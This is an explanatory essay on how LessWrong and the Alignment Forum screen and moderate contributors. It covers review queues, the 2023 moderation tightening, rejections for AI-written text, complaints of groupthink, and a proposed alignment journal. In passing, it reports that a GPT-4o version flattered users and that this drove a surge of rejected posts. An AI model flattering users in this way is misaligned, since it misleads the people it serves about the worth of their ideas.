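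The queue the team adopted in August 2021 is very similar and includes the one-sentence reason from Hase's example. Posts appear on LessWrong immediately, which addresses Habryka's worry about authors waiting for readers, and the short explanations keep the work manageable. His estimate of two or three full-time staff was for giving feedback on everything, which was far more than the few requests he was getting at the time.

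A commenter had proposed letting members share the reviewing, as users of the programming site Stack Overflow do. Habryka wanted the team to do it alone for a few months first and perhaps ask for volunteers later. The FAQ still describes administrators as making the decision.

The August FAQ also put the comparison with curators in writing, as Hase had asked, but did not include an acceptance rate or examples of successful records. The queue gave people like Hase a better way to submit work but did not change the standard for joining.

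It is unclear whether Hase ever became a member. In February 2026 his Alignment Forum profile listed only the 2021 review and did not show whether he was a member. It would look the same if the team had never invited him or if he had joined and never posted again. His LessWrong comment page, *All of Peter Hase's Comments + Replies*, showed just one comment outside the membership thread in April 2025. He continued to work on interpretability, and in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *35*) he discussed how to find and edit the beliefs of language models.

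## How LessWrong screens newcomers, and whether the Forum favours one outlook

Most newcomers reach the Alignment Forum through LessWrong, so they have to satisfy LessWrong's moderators before a full member can promote anything they write. When Peter Hase complained about membership in 2021, Habryka could fairly answer that LessWrong was open to him. Since 2023, someone with a new account and no reputation has had less reason to expect LessWrong to be open to them.

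### The 2023 tightening

LessWrong moderators seem to have checked newcomers' first contributions for years before the site changed its moderation policy in April 2023. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how LessWrong users discuss AI risk, calls this review a form of gatekeeping and cites a 2019 source for it. In the April 2023 post *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the team explained that many recent arrivals wanted to talk about AI but had no particular commitment to the site's standards of discussion. The team announced that, effective immediately, new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and users would need somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points before they could vote.

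Below the announcement, a moderator explained how they were judging individual posts. The moderator compared a first post to a university admissions essay and said it should make its main point clear in about three sentences. Fiction and long manifestos were more likely to fail, and posts about AI had to meet a higher standard because there were so many of them. The moderator advised people whose posts fell short to read for about 16 hours, spend another four on one sub-question they couldn't yet answer, and then write up what they found. The moderator was content to lose people who seemed confused and wouldn't put in those 20 hours.

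Twenty hours is a modest requirement for an aspiring researcher, but the team also expected users to have absorbed the Sequences, the long essay series on reasoning that is central to LessWrong's culture. It admitted that people could sometimes get by without them. The site's core readings ran to over half a million words.

The moderator also drafted a message giving rejected authors the usual reasons for rejection, such as weak reasoning, unclear writing or ignorance of well-known replies to an argument. Authors could write to the team but shouldn't count on an answer. In the same draft, the moderator responded to the objection that such rejections would create an echo chamber, writing that moderators tried hard not to reject posts merely because they disagreed with them, and that critics of a popular view would do best to attack the reasons behind it.

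One commenter wanted the team to say plainly that newcomers could challenge basic assumptions. The commenter thought people were worn out by hearing the same argument from a dozen new users, for example that anyone could simply unplug a dangerous computer. The distinction between challenging assumptions and repeating old arguments is sensible, but the moderators decide which arguments are old, and they are likely to find the standard replies more convincing than a critic does. The team itself said there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism".

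Newcomers may not be able to avoid this screening by submitting to the Alignment Forum's review queue. In 2021 the team promised that anything submitted there would appear on LessWrong immediately, but that promise predates the rule about new users' comments.

### What the moderators reject

The team had promised to publish rejected material with the reasons, so that anyone could check its decisions. LessWrong's *Moderation Log* now does this, at least for posts. A copy that appears to date from mid-2025 shows ten rejected posts. Moderators rejected seven for relying on AI-written text and one because they couldn't rule out AI-written text. They marked the other two "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags".

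Several of the ten were grand theories, including a model of three-dimensional time and a plan for a new economy. Judging by their openings, alignment research seems to have lost little. One rejected comment is harder to explain. It came from someone who had taught a course on AI safety and alignment at Princeton, and it linked to the materials, offered to share lecture slides and mentioned similar courses taught by others. No reason appears beside it. Somebody may have mistaken the link for advertising, but this looks like a missed contribution from the sort of academic Hase had worried about losing.

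Moderators can also limit how often users contribute without excluding them. The same log listed five of these rate limits, three on posts and two on comments.

In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone said that the amount of new content submitted to LessWrong had more than tripled, and that much of it broke the rules on AI-written text. Its chart showed a jump in rejected posts per month in March 2025, which Lightcone blamed on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users. Lightcone said it had added AI detectors and new moderation tools, which cut processing time by about 40%. If that is the saving on each item, three times as many items would still take about 1.8 times as long.

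Authors who get past the moderators still need to be noticed by someone who can promote their work. LessWrong published 748 posts in November 2025, about 25 a day, though participants in a month-long writing programme wrote 212 of them. Habryka, who was reading the site for about two hours a day, felt that its list of recent discussion wasn't showing him what he wanted to see.

### The rules on AI-written text

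*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) allowed users to include text from a large language model (LLM) if they labelled it, put it in a collapsible section, and made sure the post made sense without it. They could also quote such text when writing about AI. First-time writers could not use any LLM text.

By March 2026 the team had a new policy, set out in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must put AI text in a marked block, even if a person has edited it, and must do the same with human writing that a model has substantially revised. Computer code is exempt, as is writing that a model has only lightly edited. Authors can also use facts and arguments that a model helped them find, as long as they don't borrow its wording.

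In the discussion of the announcement, someone defending the change called it more permissive than the old policy and said software and human reviewers would still look for unmarked AI text. A moderator was more worried than their colleagues about the effect on LessWrong's culture. The moderator argued that people who publish a sentence implicitly vouch that it is worth reading, and that readers can't assume this about text from a model. An author on the other side thought a writer with a good idea could use a model to save a lot of time and improve the prose.

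These rules matter most to people who find it hard to write in English. One author in the 2025 log said they had used ChatGPT only to edit and summarise, and that all the arguments were their own, but the moderators still rejected the post. The Effective Altruism Forum has a lighter rule. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing, but careful users disclosed trivial help while some low-effort posters understated how much they had used AI. In July 2026 it began using detection software to label posts instead.

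### A newcomer's account of being banned

One newcomer tried to publish a proposal on LessWrong that used life as the measure of whether an AI was aligned. By the newcomer's account, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a moderator first found the draft too simple. The newcomer added detail, was told it was now too complex, and simplified it again. The moderator then said they had "an overall policy of not reading it in enough detail" to decide, and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post.

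The newcomer took this to mean that they had to write about something else first, which they had no interest in doing. When the conversation stopped, they emailed the team, got no answer, and raised it in an open thread on LessWrong. The team banned them. The newcomer accepted that the proposal might be wrong, but said they needed an explanation they could understand, and wondered how many others had had the same experience.

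Two people who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum also had trouble with the draft. One found the ideas scattered and the post very hard to follow. The other had only skimmed it but expected to need more than one reading. The newcomer thanked them, agreed that the paragraphs could be better ordered, and said they would have made such changes if LessWrong's moderators had asked.

Without the moderator's side, it's unclear whether the ban was for persistence, something in the open-thread comment or another reason. A single case also can't show how often moderators treat people this way. The replies suggest that the moderator was right about the draft, but that a couple of blunt sentences about its structure might have been more useful than the contradictory advice the newcomer remembered. Even a fair rejection can look like hostility to outsiders if the person rejected can't tell whether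 the problem is the idea or the writing.

### The charge of a shared outlook

Established researchers have complained about a narrow outlook too. Early in the Alignment Forum's life, users discussed what discouraged them from posting there and on LessWrong. One, evidently Rohin Shah because he described writing *Value Learning*, said that most of the audience worked from assumptions he didn't share. He first called these "the MIRI viewpoint", but that name wasn't quite right, so he settled on "viewpoint X".

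Shah associated viewpoint X with a focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which assign a number to how good each outcome is. People who held it wanted every idea to connect, step by step, to a full solution, and they cared more about exactness than about tolerating errors. They also had a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. Leaving aside newsletters and a retrospective, Shah put all of the last 20 or so posts on the Alignment Forum under viewpoint X, and he couldn't really remember a comment from outside it. He had written the earlier parts of *Value Learning* to make his own view intelligible to people with viewpoint X, but the part that gave his view received fewer votes than most of those earlier parts.

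The votes are weak evidence, since readers often drop out of a long series before the end. The count of posts is stronger evidence, although it relies on a category that Shah said he had not defined precisely. But he was an established member, so the restriction on posting did not discourage him. He missed having people there who thought as he did, and he felt obliged to answer critics whose comments he did not expect to find useful. More open membership might have brought in more people who shared his views, but Shah wasn't sure that recruiting them was a good idea. Discussion between the two sides was already hard, and some machine-learning researchers had decided not to engage with viewpoint X.

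Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made a harsher complaint in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, an open feedback thread. He said he saw a lot of groupthink on the site and slightly dreaded logging on. He argued that many of the standard ideas in alignment made no predictions that could be tested before AI "takeoff", a rapid rise in AI capability. He also thought that people who had expected it to be hard to make an AI follow requests sensibly should have learned more from GPT-4.

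Habryka replied that he was willing to bet, but he expected AI to look fine until it suddenly didn't, so his predictions for the near future would probably match Turner's. Turner disagreed, because his own theory made many detailed predictions about current systems. Another user said that quieter readers were more open-minded and were changing their views. LessWrong users could criticise the dominant view in public, as the length of this argument shows, but Turner complained that doing so changed nothing. He still thought the site had improved over the previous year or two.

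Elsewhere on LessWrong, users discussed borrowing a remedy from Community Notes, the system Twitter uses to choose which user-written corrections to display. In simplified form, it predicts each rating like this:

rating ≈ general mood + user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

Polarity is a position on the main line of disagreement, which the software works out from the ratings. The last term accounts for people liking notes from their own side, so a note gets a high helpfulness score only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. LessWrong could highlight posts in the same way, but only its team could build this because votes are private. It would work less well on the Alignment Forum if researchers with other views had stayed away, because the software can't find agreement with people who don't vote.

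### The field and the Forum

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and colleagues argued in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied how it forms through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, building the community and producing its research reinforce each other, and members carry its ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

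This claim is about the field, and it could be true even if anyone could post on the Alignment Forum. A student might pick up the same assumptions from a reading group, a careers adviser and an employer. The Forum may strengthen them by directing attention to work that existing members like, but showing this would require separate evidence, such as an up-to-date version of Shah's count. When someone linked the paper on LessWrong, commenters discussed how hard the abstract was to read.

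Moving the discussion to universities would not guarantee a neutral audience either. The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power. The issue's editors argued in an introduction, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology also limited what people could say in mainstream computer science publications. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped some of academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths.

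### Habryka's idea of renaming or closing the Forum

During the 2023 debate about moderation, a reader pointed out that if LessWrong expected everyone to know the Sequences, a researcher might have to read them before posting about interpretability on the Alignment Forum, because the two sites are linked.

Habryka replied that the team had never meant the Forum to be the central place for all alignment discussion. When it began, he said, basically everyone in the field had read the Sequences, and the aim was to have any public venue at all. Now that the field was much bigger, he rather wished alignment researchers had another forum, which would leave his team freer to shape a culture with its own background assumptions. He expected changes within months and said the team might rename the Forum, start a broader one, or close it and let others fill the gap.

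His answer makes the restriction easier to defend, because a specialist club has less duty to represent a field than the field's main public venue does. But a club called the AI Alignment Forum will look like the main venue to outsiders. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, later described LessWrong and the Alignment Forum together as the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of safety research agendas.

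Another LessWrong user thought the bar for submitting to the Alignment Forum was "way, way, way too high", and that LessWrong had therefore become the real alignment forum. A third user, who couldn't post on the Alignment Forum, wanted something between the two sites because decent AI posts were getting lost on LessWrong. This user listed four posts that deserved more attention, but struck one from the list after someone replied that it was bad.

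The changes Habryka predicted do not seem to have happened. In November 2026 the Forum was still running under the same name. Lightcone listed it among its projects in its December 2025 fundraising appeal, but the year's three biggest coding projects were all for LessWrong: rebuilding its software, improving its moderation tools and adding a new feed. Lightcone also warned that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million, so for a time a lack of money threatened the Forum more than any plan to replace it did.

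### A journal as an alternative

Some critics prefer academic review to any forum. *Against EA-Community-Received-Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises readers to put little trust in LessWrong and lists the value of peer review among the questions the effective altruism community gets wrong.

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay proposed a journal for alignment research in *An Alignment Journal* (2026). They agreed with the forum's builders that existing journals and conferences were too slow, but thought that online forums generally lacked institutional standing and a way to certify quality, and that attention there depended on fashion. Their journal would pay and credit reviewers, who would write a short guide to each accepted paper explaining whom it was for, what it contributed and where readers should be careful. Authors would also get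 a permanent, citable record, which matters much more to an academic looking for a job than an Alignment Forum label does.

Reviewers would still have to judge whether the evidence was sound, which is a problem in this field. A pilot study of ten alignment papers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample was small, and only one person coded it. A journal could ask for such checks, but ordinary peer review does not repeat a paper's experiments.

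The journal would begin with foundational work, including theories of agents and formal safety proofs, because Riedel and MacKinlay thought machine-learning conferences served that work badly. This would help theorists who need more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets. It would do less for empirical researchers who feel out of place on the Alignment Forum, although many of them can already publish at those conferences. The editors acknowledged that the journal could itself become a "status-chasing bottleneck" and promised to publish its turnaround times and measures of author satisfaction.

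The journal was still in incubation when it was announced, and the announcement gave no date for a first paper. It is unclear whether the journal has published anything since. The announcement directed readers to LessWrong for comments and discussion.
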